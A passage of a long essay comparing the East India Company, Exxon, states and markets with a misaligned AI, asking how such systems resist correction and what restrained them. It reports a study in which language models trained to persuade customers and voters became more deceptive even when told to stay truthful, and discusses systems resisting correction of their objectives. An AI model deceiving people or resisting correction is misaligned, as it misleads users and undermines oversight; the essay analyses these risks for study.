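The last two rows are far apart because in 1833 Parliament guaranteed shareholders 10.5 per cent a year, paid from Indian taxes, and could not buy them out until 1874. The Company therefore existed for sixteen years after it had lost all its functions.

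The pace was slow partly because the Company had friends in Parliament. Many MPs owned its stock, and officials who returned rich from India, Clive among them, bought seats for themselves and their allies. Shareholders fought the Regulating Act. In 1783 Charles James Fox proposed a stronger law that would have handed the Company's government and its appointments to commissioners named by Parliament. The Commons passed it, but the Company campaigned against it and George III let the Lords know that he would regard anyone who voted for it as an enemy. The Lords rejected the bill and the king dismissed the government. The next prime minister, William Pitt, passed the 1784 Act, which left most appointments with the directors. The Treasury had an interest too, because the Company had agreed to pay it £400,000 a year from 1767.

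Expiry dates helped to overcome this resistance. In 1793 Parliament renewed the Company's privileges for twenty years, and in 1813 it renewed the remaining ones for another twenty. Without a new law in 1813 or 1833, the privileges would have lapsed. The Company's supporters could block a hostile bill in an ordinary year, but in those two years they had to win a vote to keep the privileges, and both times the Company lost some of them. This seems the most useful lesson of the case for anyone designing controls on a powerful system, because a permission that expires can end even if the system's critics are no stronger than its lobbyists.

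The Company's rule ended because the people it depended on refused to serve. Most of its soldiers were Indian, and in May 1857 troops at Meerut mutinied and much of the Bengal army followed them. British forces put down the rebellion with enormous loss of life, and the following year Parliament transferred India to the Crown. So the state could end the rule of a company it had created, but it did so 93 years after the Company gained its tax rights and 85 years after Parliament first seriously regulated it.

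Even then, "switch off" overstates what happened, because the Company's army, tax system and civil service carried on under a new owner, and Indians did not regain power. Parliament also had advantages that the makers of a superintelligence might lack. It was always stronger than the Company, which repeatedly needed its loans, troops and votes.

### What Exxon's scientists forecast

Unlike the East India Company, which had no forecast of the famine, Exxon (which merged with Mobil in 1999 to form ExxonMobil) had forecasts of global warming from its own scientists decades before the worst effects. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, a 2023 paper by Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, checked how accurate those forecasts were.

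Supran and colleagues searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by company scientists for graphs or tables of future temperatures. Twelve documents, dated 1977 to 2003, contained 16 separate projections. Company scientists produced 12 of the projections with models they built or ran themselves, usually with academic partners, and took the other four from outside work. Supran's team then compared each projection with the temperatures that followed, up to 2019.

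A projection passed if its difference from the observed warming was small enough to be statistical noise, judged by a 95 per cent confidence interval. Ten of the 16 passed, or 63 per cent. Twelve passed after a correction for actual greenhouse gas emissions. Some documents gave high and low scenarios. Counting each graph or table once, instead of each scenario, raised the uncorrected result to ten out of 12, or 83 per cent. The headline range of 63 to 83 per cent comes from these counts.

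This test is lenient towards vague forecasts, since a projection with wide error bars is hard to contradict. The skill score avoids that problem:

skill = 1 − (error of the projection ÷ error of a forecast of no warming).

A perfect projection scores 100 per cent, and one less accurate than assuming no change scores below zero. The company's own models averaged 72 per cent, so their errors were typically a little over a quarter the size of those from assuming no warming. Eighteen academic and government projections from 1970 to 2007 averaged 69 per cent. The company's projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, and the independent ones averaged 0.19°C.

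Exxon's forecasts agreed with the best science of their time, and its scientists never suggested that human-caused warming would not happen. This is better evidence of what the company knew in 1982 than the forecasts' accuracy in 2019, which could have been luck. The scientists also told their superiors. One briefed Exxon's Management Committee in 1977, and a 1982 report with an in-house projection circulated widely among managers.

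In public, however, the company cast doubt on climate science. A 1988 internal memo set out a strategy to "emphasize the uncertainty". Lee Raymond, then chief executive, wrote in 2000 that scientists did not understand the climate well enough to make reasonable predictions, and in 2013 his successor Rex Tillerson called climate models "not competent". Yet the uncertainty in the company's own projections was about 21 per cent, close to the 16 per cent in independent ones. Between 1979 and 1985, its scientists had estimated that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000, give or take five years. In 1995 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change announced that it had detected a human effect. In 2004 the company still said that uncertainty limited any objective judgment of the human role.

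ExxonMobil responded to the study by saying that people who talk about how "Exxon Knew" are "wrong in their conclusions". It has also said that its understanding developed along with that of other scientists, and it points to a 2019 New York ruling that the state had not proved the company misled investors. That case concerned how ExxonMobil accounted for the future costs of climate regulation, so it did not settle whether the company's public statements were honest.

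The company's better argument is that five of the twelve documents were published papers, so it did not keep all of its scientists' work secret. Its critics also have interests of their own. Two of the three authors have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies, and the Rockefeller Family Fund helped pay for the research, as the publication record for Supran and colleagues shows. Neither fact changes the numbers, which come from documents that anyone can read. The claim that the company's knowledge kept pace with science also makes its public statements harder to defend, because by 2000 most climate scientists accepted that people were warming the planet.

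Knowledge of the harm affected Exxon's internal work. The company paid for research, and its Corporate Planning Department produced the 1982 projection as part of its forecasting. But the knowledge did not stop Exxon from selling oil or casting doubt on the science. Governments had much the same information by 1990, and most went on encouraging people to burn fossil fuels. Any large institution seems to change little in response to information about a harm when acting on that information would hurt it, so Exxon's record is weak evidence that corporations are unusually bad.

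### Russell's comparison with a misaligned AI

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, treats the oil industry as an example of his main worry about AI. In a Financial Times column that the NZ Herald reprinted, he suggested thinking of the fossil fuel industry as an AI system that people gave the fixed objective of maximising profit. He said the industry "has won" and called it "a machine that has human components but functions as a machine".

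Like Bengio, Russell (2022) argues in *If We Succeed* that the danger arises because people cannot fully specify what they want. They can specify the goal of a game of Go, but in the real world they nearly always leave something out. On this account, the oil industry's objective left out the climate, and a carbon tax is an attempt to add it.

Russell called it silly to blame the companies because "we're the ones who wrote the rules", and said that we should change them, according to the World Socialist Movement's *Stuart Russell’s 2021 Reith Lectures on ‘Living with Artificial Intelligence’*. But companies help to write the rules. The East India Company did so through its friends in Parliament, and in 2023 the research firm InfluenceMap judged that Exxon's lobbying still opposed the goals of the Paris climate agreement overall. If a system can influence its own objective, people trying to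 correct that objective have to overcome the system's resistance, which is also what Russell fears from AI.

A more serious difficulty with profit as the explanation is that state-owned companies have not been noticeably quicker than private companies to leave oil in the ground. They produce more than half of the world's oil and gas, and many of them answer to governments that want revenue, jobs or influence abroad as well as profit. Customers also wanted cheap fuel and benefited from it. The comparison still illustrates an incomplete objective, but profit is only one of several objectives that would have led to much the same result.

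### Whether to blame the firm or its people

Russell and Stross both treat the corporation as the actor. Rosenthal (2021), in *The Looming Fossil Fuel Crash*, likewise calls it a myth that brilliant billionaire chief executives are in charge, because the logic of maximising profit growth tightly constrains their decisions. The rival view is that particular people did these things because they gained from them, and that describing the corporation as a machine excuses them.

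Exxon's history cannot settle whether a corporation has goals of its own, because what was good for the company was also good for the people running it. Raymond and Tillerson ran Exxon one after the other and both cast doubt on climate science, as one would expect if the job determines what its holder says. But each man had worked there for about thirty years before taking charge, and chief executives of such companies receive much of their pay in shares. Two people with the same career and the same financial interest would probably say similar things even if the corporation had no goals of its own.

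The East India Company is a better test, because its interests conflicted with those of the people running it. According to the Dublin Review of Books' *A Licence to Print Money*, its high officials made personal fortunes through exploitation, plunder and bribery while the Company itself was heading for bankruptcy. A corporation pursuing its own profit would have stopped them. Later, Richard Wellesley, governor-general from 1798 to 1805, conquered large parts of India while the directors in London complained about the debts he was running up. On this evidence, the people view explains the Company's worst decades better than the machine view. One of Stross's own examples also fits the people view. He describes how the British transport minister Ernest Marples oversaw the closure of many railway branch lines in the 1960s while his shares in a motorway builder made him rich.

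Other harms cannot easily be traced to anyone's decision. In a World Economic Forum podcast, Russell said that social media companies probably did not intend their algorithms to polarise people, but that once an algorithm brings in a lot of money, there is pressure not to change it, "whether it's conscious or unconscious". The machine view is most plausible in cases like this. It does not fit Exxon's public campaign, because people had to write the 1988 memo and approve the strategy.

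The two views imply different remedies. If the firm's incentives cause the harm, replacing or jailing its managers achieves little, because their successors will face the same pressures. Governments should instead change what is profitable, with taxes, fines or conditions on the firm's licence. If the managers cause the harm for their own benefit, a fine on the company mostly hurts shareholders, so the managers themselves need to face prosecution, a ban from the industry or the loss of their bonuses.

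Deterring a company can take a much larger penalty than deterring the manager who makes the decision. Suppose a harmful decision earns a company £100 million, the manager responsible gets a bonus of 1 per cent of that, and the authorities catch one such decision in ten. A fine has to exceed £1 billion before the decision loses the company money on average. The manager gains only £1 million, so a personal penalty worth more than £10 million to them is enough. If the harm takes thirty years to appear, as with climate damage, the manager will have retired before the company is fined and can ignore the fine, so only a penalty that still applies in retirement would deter them.

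Personal liability can therefore work even if the machine view is largely right, because it gives a manager a personal reason to refuse a profitable order. But if managers are liable only for harms they knew about, they have a reason not to investigate. The main evidence against Exxon, for example, is research that the company paid for. A sensible law would so also penalise failing to investigate. Personal liability is also hard to apply when a harm comes from many small failures, as in the sinking of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*.

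Britain made little attempt to hold the East India Company's officials personally liable. In 1773 the House of Commons found that Clive had received £234,000 after Plassey, then resolved that he had done his country great service. Parliament impeached Hastings for misconduct in India, but the trial ran from 1788 to 1795 and the Lords acquitted him. Neither outcome is good evidence about whether the threat of punishment changes behaviour, because officials had little reason to expect to be punished.

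### The five questions applied to corporations

Corporations often pursue goals of their own, but less consistently than Stross's comparison with a paperclip maximiser suggests. Over several decades, Exxon acted as one would expect of a company protecting its profits. The East India Company often did not, because its officials wanted to use the money for other purposes.

Whether a corporation runs without anyone directing it depends on what counts as direction. People carried out every act of both companies, but in practice many people gave orders within the East India Company and no one controlled the whole. A letter from London took about six months to reach Calcutta, so the directors could neither approve a war in advance nor stop one in time, and officials there acted without supervision for most of a year.

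Since 1844, British law has made it cheap for people to found new corporations, but corporations do not copy themselves. A successful company can open branches or inspire imitators, but each needs its own staff and money. Stross says that the typical lifespan of a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, has also fallen, from 60 years in the 1950s to under 20.

The East India Company improved itself in one respect, by using its army to win the taxes that paid for a larger one. The army grew from 20,000 soldiers soon after 1765 to between 200,000 and 260,000 in 1803, doubling roughly every ten or eleven years. That is fast for an institution, but Parliament still had time to pass several laws between doublings. Earlier gains did not make later ones come faster, because conquest also brought debts.

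The East India Company was limited by its need for lenders in 1772, for a majority in Parliament whenever its privileges came up for renewal, and for its own soldiers in 1857. Exxon has needed less from its critics. Dozens of American cities, counties and states have sued it and other oil companies, but the lawsuits began long after its scientists made their first forecasts of global warming, and the company could sell oil the whole time.

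## The state as a machine made of people

Parliament could dismantle the East India Company because the British state was stronger than the Company. No comparable power exists above a state. Governments tax, imprison and conscript people, and a few have enough weapons to destroy most of the world's large cities within hours. The state was also the first organisation that people compared to a machine, well before they compared companies to machines.

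### Hobbes's artificial man

Hobbes, in *Leviathan*, began with clockwork. A watch moves itself by springs and wheels, and he saw no reason to deny that it has a kind of artificial life. He argued that people can go further and make an artificial man, bigger and stronger than a natural one, to protect them. This is the commonwealth, or state, and Hobbes gave it a full anatomy:

| In a person | In the state |
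|---|---|
| Soul | Sovereignty |
| Joints | Magistrates and other officers |
| Nerves | Reward and punishment |
| Strength | The members' wealth |
| Memory | Counsellors |
| Reason and will | Equity and laws |
| Health, sickness and death | Concord, sedition and civil war |

The state runs mainly on reward and punishment, which give each person a reason to carry out orders. In a later chapter, *Of the Liberty of Subjects*, Hobbes describes laws as artificial chains that run from the sovereign's lips to the subjects' ears. The chains are weak and hold only because breaking them is dangerous.

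Hobbes was writing in the years of England's civil war, and he wanted the machine of the state to keep running after its rulers died. Because kings and even whole assemblies die, the people who build this artificial man must also give it what his chapter on succession calls an "artificial eternity of life", meaning settled rules about who takes over. The machine's purpose was to keep its people safe, but Hobbes did not expect it to bring peace between countries. He described independent states as living in perpetual war, with cannon pointed at their neighbours.

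### States and corporations as forerunners of AI

*The Handover* (Runciman, 2023) turns Hobbes's picture into an argument about AI. Runciman, a professor of politics at Cambridge, thinks modern states and corporations are the forerunners of AI, and that people have already handed control to machines they made once before. He accepts that people built powerful artificial agents long before modern states and corporations, such as the Catholic Church and ancient Rome, but he thinks the modern ones have more in common with smart machines than with those predecessors.

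In *Lewis-Runciman transcript* (2023), Runciman told the journalist Helen Lewis that the first line of *Leviathan* calls the state a robot. He is more careful in his book, where he rejects "robot" because nobody can see or touch a state, and "AI" because Hobbes never thought the state was intelligent. Hobbes thought crowds and parliaments were stupider than the people in them, and wanted a state that would still work with a fool in charge. The state's advantage is the scale of what it can do, which Runciman calls superagency. If he is right, an artificial agent can be very dangerous without being cleverer than its members.

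Runciman calls the rise of modern states and corporations "the First Singularity", after the futurists' name for the moment when AI transforms human life. Economic growth had been nearly flat for millennia, then rose sharply over the past two centuries, and life expectancy more than doubled. He thinks modern states and corporations could spread because, unlike ancient Rome, they follow a blueprint that works almost regardless of the people and place. Denmark and South Korea, for example, are both prosperous but have little else in common. The timing is consistent with his account and also with the scientific and industrial revolutions, which he lists as rival explanations. His strongest claim is that states and corporations "facilitated" the change, which is much weaker than saying they caused it.

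He then argues that AI will act through these older agents. States and corporations paid for AI and will compete to control it, and they may come to cooperate with it in ways that leave people out. The example he gave Lewis was the dismissal of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in November 2023. However clever Altman or his company's models were, a majority on a six-person board could remove him. But Altman was back within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. The episode supports Runciman's view that organisations matter as much as algorithms, but it also shows that a board has little power once the staff refuse to work for it.

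*Cyborgs Old & New*, Smith's favourable review of the book, concludes that states and corporations are both a model for understanding AI and the best means of restraining it. But Smith also thinks they currently use AI in ways that undermine freedom, so people would have to reform these institutions before relying on them to restrain AI.

### Whether the state serves a class

Oliver Eagleton, in a hostile review in the New Statesman (2023), objects that the state was never as independent as Runciman claims, because it served a particular class by forcing open markets for investors and securing cheap labour. On this view, "we" did not hand over anything, and the millions of Indians who died under British rule certainly did not. Eagleton also complains that Runciman never defines "artificial" and seems to use it for anything collective.

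The complaint about the word is fair, but List's three conditions for agency can be used instead. A state at war meets them because it has intelligence reports that describe the world, war aims that set its goals, and an army that acts on both.

The class objection has plenty of historical support. When Parliament abolished slavery in most of the British Empire in 1833, it paid £20 million to the slave owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved. The objection fits less well with the Second World War, when Britain and the United States raised their top rates of income tax above 90 per cent. Eagleton could reply that the rich were paying to save the state that protected their property, so the objection is hard to test with tax rates alone.

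Russia after 1917 is a better test, because the property-owning class lost nearly everything, yet the new rulers soon had a state that taxed, conscripted and policed people more thoroughly than the old one. The sociologist Max Weber, whose account of bureaucracy appears in *The Anthropology of the State*, attributed this sort of continuity to the fact that officials serve an impersonal office instead of a lord, so their apparatus will work for anyone who controls it. He added that officials have power interests of their own, which usually decide the outcome when the national interest is unclear.

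A state can serve one class for a century and then another, while its officials take a share throughout. This weakens Runciman's claim that "we" handed control to the state, since many people never agreed to the handover and suffered greatly from it. It does less to weaken the claim that the state is an agent, because an agent can work for others, as a hired guard does.

### Offices that outlast their holders

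Weber explained why the apparatus is so hard to stop. Officials depend on their posts for a living and share an interest in keeping the system going. The public cannot easily replace them, because the work takes training and chaos follows if it stops. When Bismarck resigned as German chancellor, he was surprised that the ministers he had made dependent on him carried on much as before. An invading army can keep a country's administration running by replacing only the top officials.

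Officials can also frustrate the person nominally in charge. Frederick the Great of Prussia issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom, but his officials ignored them because they considered them the passing ideas of an amateur.

Translation can make offices sound even more durable than Weber claimed. In the translation of Weber (1921) in *Bureaucracy*, an office tends to continue after it has fulfilled its task. In the translation in *The Anthropology of the State*, the same sentence means only that someone always fills a vacancy. The second reading suits the passage better, since Weber was discussing whether a superior may take over a subordinate's work. He was describing how offices outlast their holders, and the passage doesn't address whether they also outlast their usefulness.

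After Belgians voted on 13 June 2010, their parties could not agree on a coalition, and no new government took office for 541 days. Guinness World Records' *Longest time without a government in peacetime* lists this as the record, and counts 589 days from the previous government's resignation. Public services ran without serious interruption, according to Washington Monthly's *How Belgium Survived 20 Months Without a Government* (2013). LSE's *The early signs are that Belgium is heading toward more political deadlock* (2014) partly credits the regional governments, which worked normally, as well as the European Union and the euro. It also cites research that linked Belgium's higher interest rates in 2011 mostly to the financial crisis rather than the deadlock.

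Belgium's outgoing ministers stayed on as caretakers, so politicians were in charge throughout, though without a fresh mandate. The case supports the idea that a modern state can keep running for a year and a half without new instructions from voters.

### Growth without more work

The historian C. Northcote Parkinson thought that offices grow whether or not they have more work to do. *Parkinson's Law* (1955), his comic article for *The Economist*, includes real figures and imagines an overworked official called A. An equal who shared the work would be a rival for promotion, so A asks for two subordinates, C and D, who each fear that the other will be promoted first. When C and D feel overworked, each gets two assistants. Seven people now do what A once did alone, and all are busy because they spend the day revising each other's drafts.

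His main evidence came from the British navy:

| | 1914 | 1928 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large warships in commission | 62 | 20 | −68% |
| Officers and men | 146,000 | 100,000 | −32% |
| Dockyard workers | 57,000 | 62,439 | +10% |
| Dockyard officials and clerks | 3,249 | 4,558 | +40% |
| Admiralty officials | 2,000 | 3,569 | +78% |

Parkinson reported this as a rise of 5.6 per cent a year, but he divided the total rise by 14. With compounding, growth from 2,000 to 3,569 in 14 years is 4.2 per cent a year. He found similar growth in the Colonial Office, which had 372 officials in 1935 and 1,661 in 1954, as the empire was breaking up.

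Comparing only two dates leaves out what happened between them. The Admiralty may have hired most of its extra officials during the First World War and then kept them, which would be a failure to shrink rather than a steady tendency to grow. New technology may also have required more paperwork, although Parkinson answered that the technical staff in the dockyards grew only half as fast as the officials in Whitehall. The growth could also be stopped, since the British government merged the Colonial Office into another department in 1966.

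*Parkinson's Law Quantified* (2008) turns Parkinson's joke into a mathematical model in which officials take on subordinates and some subordinates win promotion. The total staff then grows in proportion to e^(λt), where t is time and the growth rate λ depends on two parameters. The model shows that the motives Parkinson described would be enough to produce exponential growth, but not that they did so in the Admiralty. The paper also gives a growth rate of 6 per cent for the navy's dockyard staff, but Parkinson's table implies less than 3 per cent for dockyard clerks and under 1 per cent for dockyard workers.

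*The Decline of Organizations and the Rise of Administrators* tested Parkinson's law on two very different organisations, one of them a public education bureau, and found strong evidence that administration expands while an organisation declines. Unlike Parkinson, it attributes this growth to managers promoting favoured workers into administrative jobs to protect them from layoffs. Managers in private firms would be expected to do the same, so if this explanation is right, the growth is real but has little to do with states in particular.

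A growth rate alone doesn't show what caused the growth. *Parkinson's Law revisited* (Porter, 1980), a study of war and the growth of American government, reports that the federal government had about 1,000 employees in 1790 and more than 150,000 in 1891. That is about 5 per cent a year, similar to the rate Parkinson described, but the country was also spreading across a continent and had far more for its officials to do.

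### Selection through war

The sociologist Charles Tilly explained why such states exist. A European ruler who wanted to win wars needed money to pay soldiers. To raise it, the ruler needed tax collectors, records and courts, and enough force at home to stop local lords from keeping the revenue. These institutions remained after the war and made the next one easier to fight. Tilly summed this up in 1975 as "war made the state, and the state made war". He later compared the process to a protection racket, because rulers sold protection from dangers they had partly created.

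Rulers who failed to do this tended to lose their territory to those who succeeded. Tilly counted about 500 more or less independent political units in Europe in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. This could happen without any ruler aiming to build a modern state. Each needed only to survive the next war, and the survivors came to resemble one another, partly because they copied what worked.

This is a loose kind of selection. Marriages and inheritances also merged territories, and small countries such as Switzerland survived among much larger ones. The pressure has weakened a great deal since 1945. The United Nations had 51 founding members and now has 193, including many states that could not defend themselves against a strong neighbour. Tilly's mechanism therefore explains how states got their armies and tax offices better than it explains which states exist today.

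War also leads states to take risks that a company would avoid. Runciman told Lewis that the American state wasted more money in the Second World War than any organisation in history, on projects that would have got a company's chief executive sacked. The internet also came out of that war and the Cold War. States can take such risks because taxpayers cover the losses.

### Nuclear arsenals

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of states producing something that hardly anyone would have wanted without rivals. Suppose two hostile states must each decide whether to build them, and each ranks the four outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). State A's ranking comes first in each cell:

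| | B does not build | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A does not build | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A builds | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A prefers to build whatever B does. If B does not build, building gets A 4 instead of 3, and if B builds, it gets A 2 instead of 1. B reasons in the same way, so both build and end up with 2, although both would have preferred that neither did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The United States started its nuclear programme because it feared a German bomb, the Soviet Union followed, and Pakistan later responded to India.

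The model predicts that more states would have nuclear weapons than actually do. More than 180 have none. Some of these rely on an ally's weapons, and South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. The model also cannot explain why the United States and the Soviet Union each built tens of thousands when a few hundred would have destroyed either country. They did so partly because they feared losing weapons in a surprise attack and partly, in a way closer to Parkinson, because the American army, navy and air force each wanted their own.

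The world's stock of nuclear warheads peaked at about 70,000 in 1986, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put the total at about 12,200 at the start of 2025, nearly 90% of them Russian or American. Governments can therefore largely reverse an arms race, but they took four decades to begin cuts on this scale, and the remaining warheads could still kill hundreds of millions of people.

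In the early hours of 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He thought that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar showed nothing, so he reported a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as missile launches. At that stage of the warning process, the safeguard against such an error was Petrov's judgment. He could not have started a war himself, and his superiors might also have doubted the warning, so nobody knows how close the error came to causing one.

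States have a motive to remove people like Petrov from the launch process. Runciman compares nuclear deterrence to a game of chicken, in which the side that cannot back down has the advantage. A robot will not hesitate, so a government gains by showing its enemy that few humans stand between the order and the launch. He thinks the United States and China are already competing in this way. Lewis brought up an old thought experiment that would make launching harder, in which the launch codes are inside a bodyguard's chest and the president has to kill one person before killing thousands.

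The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the risk had been 1 per cent in each of the 77 years since the Soviet Union first tested a bomb, the chance of avoiding nuclear war throughout would be 0.99^77, or about 46 per cent. Even at an annual risk of 3.8 per cent, it would be about one in twenty. The record rules out very high annual risks, but it is consistent with either a safe system or a dangerous one that has been fairly lucky.

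### Governments or corporations as the comparison

If the worry is about the most powerful AI systems, the natural comparison is with governments, the most powerful human organisations. The record of corporations may therefore offer less reassurance than some people think. As Runciman points out, even the largest companies have no army or currency. When Facebook planned a currency called Libra, opposition from the American government and other regulators helped to end the project.

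According to a review quoted in Slashdot's *Maybe We Already Have Runaway Machines*, Runciman compares the state to a general AI, which serves many functions, and the corporation to a narrow AI, which serves particular ones.

Companies have probably been fairly safe in part because states have restrained them. The East India Company, which had an army and little supervision, conquered its neighbours and taxed a starving population, as states have done. Governments have done worse. The famine that followed the Chinese government's Great Leap Forward killed at least 15 million people between 1959 and 1961, and some estimates are more than twice as high. Lack of restraint therefore explains the worst harms better than the profit motive does.

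The strongest objection is that states exist to protect their citizens, while companies exist to make money for their owners. Many governments do protect people well, and Runciman himself thinks the world became safer and richer under them. But this purpose has not reliably prevented disaster. The official aim of China's government was the people's welfare, and states build nuclear arsenals for protection. A good official objective therefore gives only limited assurance that a powerful system is safe, whether its parts are officials or computer chips.

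The corporate comparison still fits an AI that is under a stronger authority that can fine it, inspect it or shut it down.

The comparison with governments fits an AI that nobody can overrule, so it is the better guide to the worst case. Whether it applies depends on how much power people let AI systems acquire.

### What has restrained states

Hobbes wanted subjects to obey the sovereign, but in *Of the Liberty of Subjects* he argued that they owe obedience only as long as the sovereign can protect them. He also argued that a man ordered to fight may sometimes refuse without acting unjustly, for example if he sends a capable substitute, but not if he enlisted voluntarily.

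Soldiers' refusal to obey orders has brought down governments that had survived other threats. In Petrograd in early 1917, crowds demanded bread and the authorities ordered troops to fire on them. Some did, but within a day regiments began to mutiny, and the tsar abdicated the same week. Weber had argued that modern administration makes revolution more and more impossible and leaves only the coup, in which new people take over the same machinery. Russia did have a revolution, but it also partly fits his description of a coup, because many of the tsar's officials went on to work for the Soviet state.

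Workers, taxpayers and soldiers can restrain a state when they can refuse to cooperate together and survive the consequences. The state's dependence on them is not enough by itself. Weber noted that if being indispensable gave people power, slaves would have held it wherever they did the work. A state that no longer needed its people would have even less reason to meet their demands.

Constitutions turn some of this dependence into rules. The United States Constitution forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time, so the army's funding expires unless renewed, as the East India Company's privileges did. Congress has always renewed it, so the rule has never had to stop an army that resisted. Written limits also need people who will enforce them, and many dictatorships have had good constitutions that they did not follow.

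Rival states have set the outer limit on how far any one state can expand. No state has ever ruled the whole world, and coalitions defeated both Napoleon and Hitler when they tried to dominate Europe. This restraint does harm of its own, since it works through war or the threat of it, and it gave states their reason to build nuclear weapons.

### The five questions applied to states

States most visibly pursue goals of their own in war, when they put their survival ahead of much of what their citizens and even their richest supporters want. In peacetime, their aims are harder to separate from those of officials, parties and classes.

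States can run for long periods without new direction, as Belgium did, but people still do the work and someone is usually still nominally in charge. Petrov's decision shows how much can depend on one of those people.

The claim that states copy themselves is more doubtful. Runciman considers replicability the main difference between modern states and ancient ones. The New Statesman review objects that feudalism also spread across much of the world, and that the relation between Britain and Bolivia involves far more than copying. Both points are compatible with people borrowing a design and adapting it, often after a colonial power had imposed it, and people make the copies whether the design is borrowed or imposed.

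States have improved themselves by using taxes to build armies and armies to secure more taxes, but slowly by the standards of software. At 4.2 per cent a year, the number of Admiralty officials would double in about 17 years, and more officials do not necessarily make a more capable navy. Growth in the American federal workforce also slowed over time, whereas an intelligence explosion would accelerate. The workforce grew by about 5 per cent a year up to 1891 and by a little over 3 per cent a year from then until 1979, when Porter counts 2.8 million civil servants.

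Rival states have stopped conquerors, and mutinies and revolts have ended governments. Constitutions have held mainly where soldiers, officials and taxpayers were willing to act on them.

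## Markets and the claim that capitalism is the real runaway AI

Some writers see the market as the purest case of a powerful system that runs itself. A state has a government and a company has a board, but nobody is in charge of the world wheat market. Even so, the separate decisions of the millions of people who grow, ship, mill and eat wheat usually keep shops stocked with bread. A few writers go further and say that capitalism, rather than any computer, is the runaway AI people should fear.

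### Prices as summaries of scattered knowledge

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek explained how a market can work without a manager. He argued that nobody has all the knowledge an economy depends on. Much of it is local and soon out of date, such as a shipper's knowledge that a steamer is about to sail half empty. A central planner cannot collect this knowledge through statistics, because statisticians have to lump together things whose differences matter to the person on the spot.

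In Hayek's example, if a tin mine closes or someone finds a profitable new use for tin, the metal becomes scarcer, its price rises, and users all over the world cut back without needing to know the cause. Hayek compared these users to an engineer watching the hands of a few dials.

Suppose three factories could each use one tonne of tin, worth £40,000 to the first, £30,000 to the second and £20,000 to the third. If the supply falls from three tonnes to two, the factories bid against one another until the price passes £20,000 and the third factory drops out. The remaining tin produces £70,000 of value, the most that any division of two tonnes could produce, and no one had to compare the three factories to get this result.

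The market is therefore an optimisation process, but it maximises value only as measured by what buyers will pay. If the third factory makes food cans for poor families and the first makes ornaments for rich ones, the ornament maker still gets the tin because its buyers will pay more.

The market does not meet all three of List's conditions for agency. A price reflects how scarce something is, which is a little like a belief, but nothing in a market represents a goal. No one built the market for a purpose, either. Hayek called the price system a marvel, but he thought people had stumbled on it without understanding it and were still far from making the best use of it.

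### How competition traps the competitors

Competition can also produce a result that none of the competitors wants. Suppose two firms sell identical soap, and each makes £10 million a year if neither advertises. A campaign costs £2 million and persuades nobody to wash more, but it takes £5 million of profit from the other firm. If both advertise, these transfers cancel out. Firm A's profit comes first in each cell, in millions of pounds:

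| | B does not advertise | B advertises |
|---|---|---|
| A does not advertise | 10, 10 | 5, 13 |
| A advertises | 13, 5 | 8, 8 |

Suppose two competing companies, A and B, each make £3 million more by advertising, whatever the other does. Both therefore advertise, and each ends up £2 million worse off than if neither had. American tobacco companies may have been in this position until January 1971, when Congress's ban on cigarette advertising on television and radio took effect. They spent less on advertising that year and their profits rose, though a single year's profits could have risen for other reasons.

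The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander collected 14 competitive traps, including arms races between states, in his 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*. In each, people compete for one thing and can get more of it by sacrificing something else they value. Those who make the sacrifice win, the rest copy them or disappear, and everyone ends up in roughly the same position as before but without the thing they sacrificed.

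Moloch is a monstrous god in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, and Alexander used the name for whatever keeps such traps going. He did not believe in any such being, but he explained that picturing the system as a being with a will is useful because it shows how little the system resembles one. *Moloch's bargain*, a post on the blog Language Log, quotes this explanation and links his essay to research by Batu El and James Zou, who trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. In the sales test, sales rose by about 6 per cent and deceptive marketing by 14 per cent. Deception increased even when the models were told to stay truthful.

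Alexander also explained why life is not as bad as these traps would suggest. Spare resources allow people some kindness, physical limits rule out some abuses, and people can coordinate through laws and customs. Firms also have to please the people they depend on. If a coffee plantation in Ethiopia lets its coffee get too bad, Americans will stop buying it, and if it cuts wages too far, Ethiopians will stop working there.

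This protection is fragile because it covers only what buyers and workers know about and can act on. If the plantations discover a pesticide that raises yields but makes unsuspecting customers ill, competition will push all of them to use it. If someone invents a robot that picks coffee more cheaply, the owners no longer need to offer anything to the pickers. Alexander expected technology to weaken most of these protections over time.

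*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a rebuttal on the blog Nintil, argues that Alexander's view is too pessimistic. It says he seems to assume people are 100 per cent selfish, and that making them 95 per cent selfish might be enough to change the outcome.

We can test this with the soap firms. Suppose A's owner values each pound of B's profit as much as w pounds of their own. Advertising gains A £3 million and costs B £5 million, so the owner refrains only if 5w > 3, or w > 0.6. An owner who is 5 per cent unselfish, with a w of 0.05, still advertises. More generally, if a campaign costs c and takes s from the rival, the owner refrains when w > 1 − c/s. A small w is therefore enough only when the campaign would barely have been profitable.

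Repetition is a better reason for optimism. Suppose the firms face the same choice every year, and each holds off advertising until the other starts, then advertises every year after that. Breaking the truce gains a firm £3 million this year and loses it £2 million in every later year. If the firm values a pound next year at d pounds today, the later losses are worth 2d/(1 − d) million pounds today, which is more than £3 million if d is above 0.6. Most firms that expect to survive value next year's pound at more than 60p. But a hundred soap makers would find a truce much harder to keep than two would, because some would cheat and the others would struggle to punish them without breaking the truce themselves.

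The same patience lets firms agree to keep prices high. Competition traps sellers into low prices, but buyers benefit, which is why governments prosecute cartels. Whether a competitive trap does harm overall depends on who bears the losses.

### Chiang, Alexander and the devil in Silicon Valley's image

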